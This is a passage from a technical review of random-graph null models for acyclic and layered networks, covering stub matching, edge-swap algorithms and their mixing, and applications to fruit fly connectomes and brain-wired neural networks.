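Karrer and Newman compared these predictions with the citations among 27,221 papers on high-energy physics theory, posted online between 1992 and 2003. They estimated f by counting the citations between two windows of 200 consecutive papers each, then adjusting for the number of stubs in each window. The measured values followed the predicted curves closely for citations to papers a tenth of the way through the sequence and for citations from papers nine tenths of the way through. The unordered model predicts a flat line at f = 1, which was far from the measured values.

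Because the windows average over hundreds of papers, the agreement covers the timing of citations but not finer structure. Karrer and Newman's longer paper, *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009), tests some of that structure. It adds a network of 26,084 US Supreme Court decisions, for which the predicted f also fits well. It then measures whether highly cited documents tend to cite one another, using the correlation between the in-degrees at the two ends of each citation. For the physics papers the correlation was 0.040, against a predicted 0.016, and both are negligible. For the court it was 0.184, against 0.022, so the court's citations have structure that order and degrees don't explain.

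The predicted correlations of 0.016 and 0.022 are small but not zero, whereas an unordered configuration model predicts none, so order alone can create correlations between degrees.

Comparing a network with a null that keeps degrees can also miss a process that works through degrees. In preferential attachment, a model of growing networks, each new paper cites older ones with probability proportional to their current citations plus a constant r. A paper that receives k citations contributes the factors r, r + 1, up to r + k − 1 to the probability of the whole network, and these depend only on k. The remaining factors depend on how many papers and citations exist at each step, which is the same in every history if each paper makes a fixed number of citations. All matchings with the same degrees are therefore equally likely, and Karrer and Newman conclude that preferential attachment is a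 special case of their model. The process creates hubs, but they would not look unusual compared with this null, because the null keeps their degrees fixed.

### Layers and repeated edges

Karrer and Newman's model orders individual nodes, but the nodes within a layer of a neural network have no order. With a small change, the algorithm can work on layers instead. If edges point from earlier layers to later ones, as in a neural network, it takes the layers in turn and joins all of a layer's in-stubs to free out-stubs in earlier layers before making that layer's own out-stubs available. The proof of uniformity still works because the number of free out-stubs when the algorithm reaches a layer depends only on the degrees.

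Repeated edges are a harder problem. The λ condition is sufficient only because the model allows two nodes to share several edges. For example, if paper 1 has two in-stubs and paper 2 has two out-stubs, the only possible graph has a double edge. Repeated edges also make some graphs more likely than others. Karrer and Newman illustrate this with four nodes and three edges, where papers 1 and 2 have one and two in-stubs, and papers 3 and 4 have two and one out-stubs. Of the six possible matchings, four give a graph without repeats and two give a graph in which paper 3 cites paper 2 twice. Exchanging the stubs at both ends of a double edge reproduces the same matching, so a graph with one double edge has half as many matchings as a graph without repeats.

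Karrer and Newman consider repeated edges unimportant in large, sparse networks, where they make up a share of the edges of order 1/n. But graphs made from neural networks can be small and dense. The eight-node example from the start has 86,400 matchings that respect its layers and total degrees, and only 32% of them have no repeated edge. The matchings without repeats correspond to 24 graphs with 1,152 matchings each, so redrawing whenever a matching has a repeat would sample the 24 graphs uniformly. In a larger network of similar density, almost every draw would contain a repeat, and this approach would take far too long.

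*Generating graphs randomly* (2022), a survey of sampling algorithms, lists efficient sampling for arbitrary degree sequences as an open problem for general graphs. A solution exists for bipartite graphs, whose edges all run between two groups of nodes. A single pair of layers is a bipartite graph, so the problem is easier when each layer pair can be randomised separately.

The usual alternative is to start from the observed graph and make many edge swaps, rejecting any that would create a repeated edge or break the order. Carstens (2017), in *Topology of complex networks*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, recommends this "ordered switching model" for acyclic networks. Carstens and Horadam (2016), in *Switching edges to randomize networks*, show that the program must count a rejected swap as a step that leaves the graph unchanged. In their example, there are five possible graphs, and each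 should appear 20% of the time. If the program counts only successful swaps, one graph appears 25% of the time and the others 18.75% each, because that graph can be reached in one swap from more of the other graphs. *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences* argues that the common versions of both matching and swapping can sample unevenly.

Ignoring the order does little harm for some purposes. In *Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks*, Carstens (2013) looked for motifs, small patterns that occur more often than in random graphs, in three real acyclic networks and found the same three-node motifs whether or not the null graphs kept the order. The anti-motifs, patterns that occur less often than expected, differed. Some of those found with ordinary swaps contained directed cycles, which no acyclic network can contain, so their absence only reflects the order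 of the nodes. Three networks are too few to conclude that the motifs would agree in every layered network.

### Exact and average constraints

Karrer and Newman also describe a model that keeps each node's observed in-degree and out-degree only on average. It draws the number of edges between each pair of nodes independently from a Poisson distribution with mean P_ij, so the degrees and the total number of edges vary from graph to graph.

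Relative to the mean, degrees vary most for nodes with few edges. An in-degree with an expected value of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. A node with an expected in-degree of 1 has no incoming edges in 37% of the graphs. In a neural network, that node would be a unit without input, even if the observed network has no such unit. In the four-paper example, the total number of edges has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

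Independent edges make formulas simpler, and the researcher can choose the values of P_ij freely. These values need not come from a degree sequence, so they could also reproduce the density between every pair of layers on average. Exact degrees are better for rich clubs and other statistics defined by degree, because under an average constraint the set of nodes above a given degree changes from one null graph to the next. The comparison then mixes changes in which nodes are hubs with changes in how the hubs connect.

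### Four ways to randomise an acyclic graph

Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, preferred swaps to stub matching for two reasons. The first is that many degree sequences can't produce a graph, but this is a weak objection because a sequence taken from an observed graph can. The second is that real networks are finite and have densely connected regions. This objection is stronger because stub matching can produce repeated edges in such networks.

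Their four methods combine two choices:

- Keep each node's in-degree and out-degree separately, or only the total of the two.
- Keep the sizes of the connected components (groups of nodes linked by some path, whatever the arrows' direction), or let them change.

To preserve only each node's total degree, the researchers ignored edge directions, swapped edges, numbered the nodes at random and directed each edge according to the numbers. The resulting graph is acyclic, but its node order is unrelated to the original order.

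To keep in-degrees and out-degrees, they first had to recover an order. They removed all nodes without outgoing edges, then all nodes that had none left after that, and so on until the graph was empty. Each round gives one layer. In the eight-node example, the first round removes g and h, the second d, e and f, and the third a, b and c, which matches the original layers. But if c's only edge went to g instead of f, c would be removed in the second round and wrongly placed in layer 2. The layers of a neural network are already known, so researchers should use those.

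Goñi and colleagues numbered the nodes at random, subject to the constraints of the layers, and accepted a swap only if both new edges agreed with the numbering. This rules out cycles, but a swap can still put an edge between two nodes in the same layer, because they also have different numbers. For a neural network, the program has to compare layers instead of node numbers.

Keeping connected components intact matters for sparse graphs. Ordinary swaps that kept only total degrees split one network's 18 components into 205. To prevent this, the researchers chose three edges in a row, such as w–x–y–z, and rearranged them into w–y–x–z. The four nodes keep their degrees and stay connected through the middle edge, x–y.

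### Joint entropy in three real networks

Goñi and colleagues measured whether certain degrees tend to occur together at the two ends of an edge. Their statistic is the joint entropy

H = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(x, y),

where P(x, y) is the share of edges that join a node of degree x to one of degree y. Low entropy means that a few combinations of degrees account for most edges. They calculated it for total degrees and for three combinations of in-degree and out-degree, and called a z-score significant beyond ±3.27.

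Two artificial graphs served as controls, with 500 randomised versions for each method. A random acyclic graph with 600 nodes and 6,000 edges never differed significantly from its null graphs, while a graph built so that nodes of similar degree connect always differed significantly, with z-scores of −40 or lower.

The real networks were the cell lineage of the worm *C. elegans*, with edges from each cell to its daughters; a set of papers related to Stanley Milgram's 1967 article on the small-world problem; and the links between PhD advisors and students in theoretical computer science. The table gives the z-scores for the two methods that keep component sizes.

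| Network | Degrees kept | Total degrees | In–out | In–in | Out–out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lineage | Total only | −0.6 | −205.9 | −167.4 | −92.9 |
| Cell lineage | In and out | 0.4 | 1.3 | undefined | −2.7 |
| Milgram citations | Total only | −10.5 | −8.6 | −7.8 | −4.8 |
| Milgram citations | In and out | −7.4 | −7.4 | −1.4 | −8.6 |
| PhD advisors | Total only | −4.5 | −26.1 | −36.1 | 6.7 |
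| PhD advisors | In and out | −5.3 | −0.3 | 3.3 | −4.5 |

Goñi and colleagues report that real acyclic graphs look unusually ordered when the null ignores edge direction, and close to random, with some deviations, when the null keeps it. The cell lineage fits this best because every cell except the founders has exactly one mother, so nearly every in-degree is 1. Randomizing the edge directions destroys that pattern and raises the in–in entropy from 0.116 to 3.67 bits, so the z-score of −167 just reflects the fact that cells have one mother.

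The absence of an effect under the stricter null is just as uninformative, because fixing every in-degree also fixes the in–in entropy. All 500 null graphs have an in–in entropy of 0.116, with a standard deviation of zero, although the swaps had replaced about 90% of the edges.

The Milgram network is the main exception, since three of its four entropies remain significant. When the null kept only total degrees, its mean in–out entropy was about 0.8 bits above the observed 7.38. When it kept in-degrees and out-degrees, the gap fell to 0.07 bits, so the network is close to random in the size of the difference. The z-score still changed little, from −8.6 to −7.4, because the null standard deviation fell from 0.1 to 0.01. Hubs linked to a large share of all nodes also limited the swaps, leaving about 30% of the original edges in place at the end.

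The PhD network's in–in entropy is slightly above the null mean if component sizes stay fixed (z = 3.3) and well below it if they don't (z = −8.3). The published version of *Exploring the randomness of directed acyclic networks* (2010) repeats the tests on real networks using only the two methods that keep in-degrees and out-degrees, so the contrast between ignoring and keeping direction in real networks comes from the preprint alone. Most results barely changed, but the z-score of 3.33 became 3.22, just short of significance.

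### How layer-pair density drifts

Swapping edges can change the density between pairs of layers even when the null graph keeps layer order and total degrees. For example, a swap can replace an edge from layer 1 to layer 3 and an edge from layer 2 to layer 4 with edges from layer 1 to layer 4 and from layer 2 to layer 3. Over many swaps, the changes in density can become large.

Suppose a network has four layers of 20 nodes, with no edges from layer 1 to layer 4 and 60 edges between every other pair of layers. Applying Karrer and Newman's formula to whole layers gives the average number of edges between each pair in the null graphs.

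| Layer pair | Observed edges | Null mean | Observed density | Null density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 60 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 to 3 | 60 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 to 4 | 60 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 to 3 | 60 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 4 | 60 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.05 |

The number of edges from layer 1 to layer 4 has a standard deviation of about 3 across the matchings, so the observed count of zero has a z-score of −6.7. If the architecture has no connections between those layers, this z-score only reflects the design. Any statistic that depends on long skip edges would differ for the same reason.

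Layer-pair counts can drift much more in deeper networks. With L layers, fixing the total degrees leaves (L − 2)(L − 3) / 2 of these counts free to vary independently. That is none for three layers, one for four, and 435 out of 496 for a 32-layer transformer. Allowing swaps only between edges that join the same two layers keeps every layer-pair count fixed.

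## Swapping edges only within the same pair of groups: the fruit fly larva connectome

Swapping only edges that join the same two layers preserves the number of edges between each pair of layers and each node's degree within each pair. The method works for any division of nodes into groups, and a 2026 study of the fruit fly larva's brain applies it to classes of cells instead of layers.

### The algorithm

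The program starts from the observed graph and repeats these steps:

1. Pick two edges at random, u→v and x→y. The picks are independent, so both can land on the same edge.
2. If u and x are in different layers, or v and y are, leave the graph unchanged.
3. If the graph already has an edge u→y or x→v, leave the graph unchanged.
4. Otherwise, replace the two edges with u→y and x→v.
5. Count one step, whether or not the graph changed.

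After a set number of steps, the program saves the current graph as one null graph.

In the eight-node example, the edges a→d and c→f can swap targets to become a→f and c→d. The edges a→e and d→h can't, because a and d are in different layers.

Because v and y share a layer, a successful swap replaces one outgoing edge from each of u and x with another into that same layer. Likewise, v and y each lose one incoming edge and gain another from the same layer. All per-pair degrees stay the same, so the total degrees, layer-pair densities and layer order do too.

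No swap involves edges from two different layer pairs, so each pair is a separate problem. *Equitable Partition Realizability for Dynamics-preserving and Privacy-aware Network Reconstruction* (2026) proves a general version for undirected graphs. If we specify how many edges each node has to each group, a matching graph exists exactly when one exists for each pair of groups and within each group. Because the layer pairs are separate, the number of null graphs is the product of the numbers for each pair. In the eight-node example, there are 5 possible graphs from layer 1 to layer 2, 2 from layer 2 to layer 3, and 1 from layer 1 to layer 3, which gives the total of ten.

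In a deep network, step 2 discards most of the picks. If a 32-layer transformer has the same number of edges in each of its 496 layer pairs, two random edges belong to the same pair once in 496 tries on average. A faster program picks the first edge from the whole graph and the second from the same layer pair as the first. This doesn't favour any graph, because the number of edges in each pair never changes.

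### Why swaps can reach every graph

The null ensemble should include every graph with the required degrees, so a series of swaps must connect any such graph to any other. *Graph realizations constrained by skeleton graphs* (Erdős, Hartke and colleagues, 2015) credits Herbert Ryser with proving in 1963 that such a series exists for two-layer graphs.

One way to prove it is to take two graphs, G and H, with the same two layers and the same degrees. Colour an edge red if only G has it and blue if only H has it. Every node has as many red edges as blue ones, so we can go from the earlier layer to the later one along a red edge, return along a blue edge, and continue until the walk closes. Take the shortest closed walk of this kind, and suppose it begins with u→v (red), x→v (blue) and x→y (red). The next move depends on the edge u→y:

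- If G doesn't have u→y, swap u→v and x→y in G for u→y and x→v.
- If both graphs have u→y, swap u→y and x→v in H for u→v and x→y.
- If only G had u→y, that red edge could replace the first three edges and make a shorter closed walk, which is impossible.

Each swap reduces the number of red edges by at least one, so the two graphs eventually become identical. We can therefore turn G into H by applying the swaps made in G and then undoing those made in H.

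Directed graphs in general have no such guarantee. Abuissa, Riondato and Upfal note in *DiNgHy* that swaps can't reverse a directed triangle, p→q→r→p, although the reversed triangle has the same degrees. *Unbiased degree-preserving randomization of directed binary networks* (Roberts and Coolen, 2012) therefore adds a move that reverses triangles. Layered networks don't need it because they have no cycles.

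### Why rejected swaps count as steps

The program also has to give every graph the same probability. With m edges, each possible swap and its reverse both have probability 2/m² per step. So if all graphs are equally likely at one step, each gains as much probability as it loses, and they remain equally likely at the next. Fosdick and colleagues observe that most incorrect programs fail to count the current graph again after a rejected swap.

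A program could instead choose only among the possible swaps and always carry one out. Roberts and Coolen call the number of swaps possible from a graph its mobility, and show that such a program visits each graph with probability proportional to its mobility. The program has the same bias on the five possible wirings between layers 1 and 2 in the eight-node example as on Carstens and Horadam's five graphs. The observed wiring allows four swaps and the others allow three each, so the program visits the observed wiring 25% of the time, rather than the 20% that equal sampling would give.

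The bias can be much larger. Roberts and Coolen tested a network in which one node sends an edge to each of 25 middle nodes, and each of those sends an edge to a final node. There are 601 graphs with these in- and out-degrees. The original has mobility 600 and each of the others has 47, so a program that accepts every possible swap produces the original one time in 48 instead of one time in 601. (If the three groups of nodes are layers, the other 600 graphs break layer order, because each has an edge between two middle nodes. The layered null has only one graph.)

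Roberts and Coolen correct the bias by accepting a possible swap with probability

n(current) / (n(current) + n(proposed)),

where n is the mobility. This made their program less than 10% slower. Counting rejected swaps also removes the bias, and the program never has to calculate a mobility.

In practice the bias is often small. For the whole eight-node network, accepting every possible swap raises the mean number of triangles only from 1.400 to 1.405. Roberts and Coolen found no significant difference in two gene regulation networks with several thousand nodes, and showed that the bias disappears in large networks with a narrow range of degrees. But the correct method is no harder to program, so there is little reason to risk the bias.

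Allowing both picks to land on the same edge also keeps the reachable graphs from depending on whether the number of steps is even or odd. Suppose the program handles one layer pair at a time, and every node in that pair has exactly one edge. Any two different edges can then swap, so without repeated picks the graph would change at every step, and half of the possible graphs would be unreachable after an even number of steps.

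### How long to keep swapping

The guarantee of equal probabilities holds only in the long run. Early in the process, the graph still resembles the observed one. Losing this resemblance is called *mixing*, and researchers can check for it in several ways.

Edge displacement is the share of the original edges that the new graph lacks. Roberts and Coolen reported displacements of 0.8 and 0.94 for their two gene networks. A perfectly mixed graph rarely reaches 1, because some original edges return by chance and others are frozen, which means they appear in every graph with the required degrees. In the eight-node example, d has edges to both nodes in layer 3, so d→g and d→h are frozen. So is a→g, the only edge from layer 1 to layer 3. The average displacement over all ten graphs is 0.26, and the highest is 0.4. Displacement is therefore a useful sign of mixing when it stops rising as the program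 runs longer, whatever its value.

The program must also run enough steps between saved graphs. Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, estimated how many are needed by tracking degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes with similar degrees to connect. They ran ten chains (separate sequences of swaps) on each network and looked for the smallest gap at which successive values were no longer correlated. A gap of 2m steps was enough for 86% of 103 networks without repeated edges or self-loops.

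The exceptions were mostly dense networks, in which the program rejects many swaps because one of the new edges already exists. If ρ is the density, the probability of this is roughly

1 − (1 − ρ)² = 2ρ − ρ².

It is 25% at a density of 0.134, the highest density for which Dutta and colleagues recommend a gap of 2m, and rises to 75% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.9. In a layered network, ρ is the density of the layer pair, so a network that is sparse overall can still have dense pairs that mix very slowly. Dutta and colleagues studied undirected networks without layers, so their rule is only a starting point here.

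Theory doesn't give a usable number of steps. *Efficiently sampling the realizations of irregular, but linearly bounded bipartite and directed degree sequences* (2017) covers several cases in which the required number grows only polynomially with network size, including two-layer graphs where every node in one layer has the same degree. But Dutta and colleagues consider the proven bounds too high for practical use. *Moments of Uniform Random Multigraphs with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2019) offers a rough minimum of m log m successful swaps, where m is the number of edges, which is enough to move almost every edge at least once.

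Another check is to run chains from different starting graphs. If they give the same mean and standard deviation for the statistic of interest, they have probably mixed. Fosdick and colleagues warn that independent starting graphs are hard to find, but a simple method can build one for two layers. It goes through the nodes of the earlier layer in turn and connects each to the nodes of the later layer that still need the most incoming edges. The resulting graph has the right degrees and usually looks quite different from the observed one.

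*Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026) compares chains of different lengths on a two-layer network with 637 edges. The program accepted only 13% of proposed swaps. The null means agreed to within 0.1% across chain lengths, but the standard deviations varied, so a z-score would be less reliable than a ratio. To check for programming errors, the study also measures patterns whose counts depend only on the degrees, so their null standard deviation must be zero. In a layered network, the number of two-edge paths can serve as the same check, because each node contributes its in-degree times its out-degree.

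The Curveball algorithm can help when swaps mix too slowly. It takes two nodes in one layer, pools the neighbours they don't share, and redistributes these at random so that both nodes keep their degrees. One step can therefore move many edges. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) describes it as mixing substantially faster than swapping.

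### How many graphs the constraints allow

A null ensemble can be too small for any test. Suppose layer 1 contains nodes a and b, layer 2 contains c and d, and layer 3 contains e and f. Nodes a and b each send one edge to layer 2 and one to layer 3, and c, d, e and f each have one incoming edge.

If the null keeps per-pair degrees, a connects to either c or d and to either e or f, and b takes the other two nodes. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 graphs. If the null keeps only layer order and total degrees, a can connect to any two of the four nodes, which gives 6 graphs. In the two extra graphs, one of a and b connects only to layer 2 and the other only to layer 3.

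The smallest possible p-value is 1/4 under the stricter null and 1/6 under the looser one, no matter how many graphs are drawn. Among 1,000 draws from the stricter null's four graphs, about 250 are copies of the observed graph, and each counts as reaching the observed value.

The number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of edges. If a and b each send ten edges to each layer, and both layers have 20 nodes with one incoming edge each, fixing per-pair degrees allows about 34 billion graphs and fixing only total degrees allows about 138 billion. The smallest possible p-value is then limited by the number of graphs drawn. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* sets that number according to how many tests the researcher runs. For example, someone who tests each of a transformer's 496 layer pairs, with a Bonferroni correction to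 an overall level of 0.05, needs p-values as low as 0.05/496, which requires at least 9,919 null graphs.

Dense layers remain a problem at any size, because a complete layer pair allows only one graph and a pair missing two edges allows at most two, even when each layer has a thousand nodes. Unpruned networks therefore still need a threshold or a weight shuffle.

### Keeping total degrees and layer-pair counts, but not per-pair degrees

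Keeping per-pair degrees can be too strict for some questions. For example, it can't test whether certain nodes send unusually many of their edges to distant layers, because each node sends the same number of edges to each layer in every null graph as in the original. Keeping only total degrees and layer order lets the layer-pair counts change. The natural compromise is to keep total degrees and layer-pair counts, but let each node distribute its edges over layers differently.

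Mathematicians call the table of edge counts between groups a partition adjacency matrix. Erdős and colleagues give a rule for swaps that preserve it. In the algorithm above, u and x must be in the same layer, or v and y must be, but not necessarily both. In the six-node example, a→c and b→f can become a→f and b→c because a and b share a layer. This leads to the two graphs that the stricter null excludes.

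These swaps don't always reach every graph. Erdős and colleagues found a counterexample with eight nodes in two groups of four. The degrees are 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, with seven edges between the groups and three inside each. Only three graphs satisfy these conditions. A single swap turns one of them into another, but no permitted swap leads to the third. For two groups, they prove that a program can reach every graph if it can also make two swaps at once whose changes to the edge counts cancel out.

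That counterexample has edges inside the groups, which a layered network doesn't. But Erdős and colleagues report that the same problem can occur when an even number of groups form a ring and edges run only between neighbouring groups. If we treat each node's outgoing and incoming edges separately, a four-layer network with skip edges contains such a ring, because layers 1 and 2 both have edges to layers 3 and 4. Deeper networks contain many overlapping rings, which the paper's results for rings don't cover.

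It can be hard to tell whether any graph satisfies a given set of degrees and group counts. Czabarka, Székely and colleagues (2017), in *An algebraic Monte-Carlo algorithm for the Partition Adjacency Matrix realization problem*, support a conjecture that the general problem is NP-complete, which would mean that there is probably no fast method for solving it. Their randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of groups, but they describe it as very far from practical. A researcher with an observed network doesn't have to solve this problem, because that network already satisfies the constraints, but still needs to know whether swaps starting from it sample the other graphs fairly.

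Thibault, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2024), in *On the Uniform Sampling of the Configuration Model with Centrality Constraints*, studied edge swaps under a different constraint, which fixes each node's position when the least connected nodes are repeatedly removed. They proved that ordinary swaps can't reach every valid graph in some small cases, but their experiments suggest that this problem doesn't matter in many practical ones. Moves that rearrange more than two edges at once make it even less likely. No comparable result guarantees that the problem is minor for layered networks, so running several chains from different starting graphs is especially useful here.

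Another solution is to allow repeated edges. *Polaris* (Preti, Gionis and colleagues, 2024) presents a null model for political networks, where a node's colour marks its side in a debate. The model keeps each node's degree and the number of edges between each pair of colours. *Polaris* proves that swaps can reach every graph with the same degrees and edge counts if repeated edges and self-loops are allowed. This suits data such as retweets, where one person can endorse another many times, but not a neural network with at most one connection per pair of units.

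*Scaling laws in empirical networks* combines the two approaches. It generates graphs with the exact degrees and group counts, then removes repeated edges with swaps that preserve both. This is practical for large networks, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that all the resulting graphs are equally likely.

### Cell classes in the larval brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) uses the connectome of a fruit fly larva to separate the effects of exact wiring from those of simpler features such as degrees. The map has 3,013 neurons, and the study focuses on a core of 2,825 with 109,438 directed connections. Each connection's weight is its number of synapses.

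Therianos built a simple simulation of the core, without training or fitting. At each step, a neuron's activity depends on its previous activity and the weighted activity of the neurons that connect to it. Therianos scaled the weights so that activity fades without input. The simulation omits most of the biology, including the difference between excitation and inhibition, so the results describe the wiring diagram, not a living larva.

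The study compares the core with three kinds of random network:

- The Gaussian control keeps only the numbers of neurons and connections, and draws new weights from a normal distribution.
- The degree null uses swaps across the whole core, which keep every neuron's in-degree and out-degree.
- The block null divides the neurons into 18 cell classes and swaps two connections only if their sources share a class and their targets share a class.

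The degree and block nulls have 1,000 graphs each. Every weight stays with its source neuron during a swap, so out-strengths stay the same but in-strengths can change.

The cell classes correspond to layers, and the 18-by-18 table of connection counts corresponds to layer-pair densities. But the connectome is not a layered DAG, because every neuron in the core can reach every other, 26% of connections are reciprocated, and neurons in the same class can connect. The proof that swaps reach every graph therefore applies only to connections between different classes. Within a class, directed triangles could still prevent swaps from reaching some graphs.

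For the block null, Therianos reports a displacement of 0.835 and a frozen share below 0.0001, and considers the mixing nearly complete. The displacement alone can't confirm this, because the remaining 16.5% could reflect either chance overlap or too few swaps. But every null graph starts as a copy of the connectome, so too few swaps would leave the null graphs too similar to it and probably make the measured differences smaller.

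### What each null explains

The table shows some of the main measurements. The amplification ratio compares the largest possible growth of activity in one step with its long-run growth. The mushroom body is the insect's learning centre. The leading modes are the patterns of activity that fade most slowly.

| Measurement | Connectome | Degree null (mean) | Block null (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification ratio | 1.325 | 1.309 | Not tested |
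| Neurons active under limited input | 19.9% | 66.8% | 39.2% |
| Mushroom body's weight in driving the four leading modes | 0.442 | 0.205 | Not tested |
| Clustering | 0.237 | 0.055 | Not tested |
| Modularity (division into communities) | 0.499 | 0.091 | Not tested |

Degrees and weights almost fully explain the amplification ratio. The connectome's ratio is higher than that of 98% of the null graphs, but the difference is only about 1%. Therianos notes that fixed out-strengths limit how much this ratio can change, so part of the agreement results from how the null graphs are constructed.

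Wiring had its clearest effect on how far activity spread. Therianos sent random input through 80 neurons that connect into the core and counted how many core neurons became noticeably active. In the connectome, 561 core neurons (19.9%) did, while in the Gaussian control essentially the whole core did. Activity reached fewer core neurons in the connectome than in any of the 1,000 graphs from either the degree null or the block null, with z-scores of −60.6 and −29.8, respectively.

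The percentages are more informative than these very large z-scores. Moving from the degree null to the block null lowers the active share by 27.6 percentage points, and moving from there to the connectome lowers it by another 19.3. Cell classes therefore account for about 59% of the difference that degrees leave unexplained. With only the degree null, we would have attributed that whole difference to the exact placement of connections.

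The remaining difference is largest in the mushroom body. In the block null, 95% of its Kenyon cells, the neurons that store associations, become active, compared with 6.5% in the connectome. But the mushroom body has only 231 neurons, about 8% of the core, so more than half of the 19.3-point difference must come from other neurons. For the neurons that carry signals out of the brain, the block null and the connectome give nearly the same result.

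Therianos describes the block null as keeping total degrees and the number of connections between each pair of classes. Its swaps also keep each neuron's number of connections to every class, because both targets must be in the same class. Some of the 27.6 points may therefore depend on how individual neurons divide their connections among classes, rather than on the totals between classes. A null that kept only total degrees and the totals between classes could separate the two effects, but sampling from it is the harder problem described above.

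The 19.3 points may also have more than one cause. Therianos restored each neuron's in-strength in a rewired graph, without keeping the cell classes, and recovered about 37% of the confinement. Neither in-strength nor cell class alone reproduces the connectome's pattern, but a null that kept both might come closer.

The study's other main finding has weaker support. The mushroom body drives the leading modes far more strongly than in the degree null (z = 14.7), and Therianos concludes that this too depends on the exact placement of synapses. But the study compared only the spread of activity with the block null. The mushroom body consists of a few distinctive cell classes, so the number of connections between classes could explain much of its influence on the modes. It could also explain much of the clustering and modularity, since swaps across the whole core break up the classes.

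A smaller test used two groups of neurons that are much closer to two layers of a neural network. In the mushroom body's input region, projection neurons carry smell signals to a larger group of Kenyon cells. Therianos measured how much the number of independent activity patterns grows from the first group to the second, then made 30 null graphs by swapping only the connections between them. In the best of three simulation runs, the number grew by a factor of 1.535 in the connectome, more than in any of the 30 null graphs. But the average over the three runs was 1.420, compared with a null mean of 1.367 and a standard deviation of 0.080, which gives a z-score of only 0.66. Therianos therefore withdrew the claim that the exact wiring causes the growth.

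## Adding the degree sequence: brain-wired networks that lost their advantage

Therianos simulated a connectome without training it, but other researchers train networks wired like a fly's brain and compare them with randomly wired ones. If the brain-wired network does better than a random graph with the same number of edges, the reason could be its exact wiring or just its degrees. Three studies from 2026 used null graphs that keep each node's degree to separate these explanations. One brain-wired network lost its advantage, another kept it, and the third study, of models trained on gene activity, had mixed results.

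None of the graphs in these studies is a layered DAG. The connectomes contain many loops, and the gene study links each gene to its nearest neighbours, which produces no layers. The edge swaps therefore had no layer order to preserve.

### A fly visual system that learned no faster

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) uses flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 edges, of which 12,380 run from a neuron to itself. The connectome determines which neurons connect. Neurons of the same type share parameters, as do edges of the same type, so training adjusts only 734 parameters in the network, plus a linear decoder that turns the network's activity into an answer.

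The task was to identify the direction of a moving edge in 12 video clips, which covered six directions and two brightness levels. The decoder produced the cosine and sine of the angle, and the loss was the mean squared error. Dhiman compared the networks after 5 and 10 training steps, using three random seeds.

The first control graph kept the connectome's numbers of neurons, edges and self-loops, but placed all other edges uniformly at random. Both the connectome and the random graph started from parameters already trained on the connectome. After five steps, the connectome had a loss of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random graph. Its mean activity was about a third as high (0.656 against 1.861), and it finished in 252 seconds, compared with 309 for the random graph.

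Dhiman then changed the starting parameters and the control graph one at a time. The table shows the control's value minus the connectome's, so a positive number means the connectome did better.

| Starting parameters | Control graph | Steps | Loss | Activity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the connectome | Random | 5 | 0.184 | 1.206 | 57 |
| Trained on the connectome | Random | 10 | 0.058 | 0.640 | 99 |
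| Shared random values | Random | 5 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 58 |
| Shared random values | Random | 10 | −0.002 | 0.020 | 370 |
| Shared random values | Same in- and out-degrees | 5 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 8 |
| Shared random values | Same in- and out-degrees | 10 | −0.002 | −0.009 | 4 |

The loss advantage and most of the activity difference disappeared once both networks started from random parameters, before Dhiman preserved any degrees. The degree-preserving null removed only the small remaining activity difference, and slightly reversed it.

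Five rewired graphs with three seeds each gave the same result. After five steps, the mean loss was 0.5155 for the connectome and 0.5172 for the rewired graphs, a difference smaller than the standard deviations, which were above 0.006. The connectome still ran faster, taking 123 seconds against 133, but Dhiman doesn't count this as a benefit of the wiring because running time also depends on how the program stores the edges in memory.

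*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) shows how misleading trained starting parameters can be. Liu rotated the flyvis wiring by 180 degrees. With the right decoder, the rotated network can do almost as well as the original, with a typical error of 5.36 compared with 5.25. With the original's trained parameters and decoder, its error was 7.01, worse than the 5.77 of a network that detects no motion at all. Scrambling the spatial pattern of the connections, which does real damage, raised the error only to 5.74. The comparison therefore penalised an almost equivalent network more than a damaged one in all 50 trained versions of flyvis that Liu tested.

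Dhiman also compared the networks before training. Mean activity was 0.568 in the connectome and 0.577 in the degree-preserving graphs, a difference of 1.64%, and the gradients were of similar size. A network that starts with much stronger activity can learn at a different speed, which could hide an effect of the wiring or create a false one. The comparison makes a large mismatch in starting activity or gradients unlikely. But activity could still grow or fade differently over time, because Dhiman did not match the graphs' spectral radius, which governs that growth or decay.

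### Why the result is weaker than it looks

Five or ten steps may be too few for any network to learn the task, and networks that have learned nothing will have similar losses whatever their wiring. The six directions are evenly spaced, so a decoder that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of exactly 0.5 per coordinate. If the reported losses are averages over the two coordinates, as is usual in software, a loss of 0.516 is no better than that. (Dhiman's formula adds the two errors, which would give the zero decoder a loss of 1.) Liu trained the flyvis connectome from scratch on a different task, estimating motion in scenes from a computer-animated film. After 20,000 steps, it was still no better than a network that detects no motion.

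The degree-preserving graphs were also close to the connectome. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each, and a swap changes two edges, so at least two thirds of the 1.5 million edges never moved. If the swaps chose edges at random, the expected share is about 72%. Some of the similarity between these graphs and the connectome therefore comes from how the graphs were made. This affects the activity result most, since the loss difference had already disappeared in the comparison with a fully random graph.

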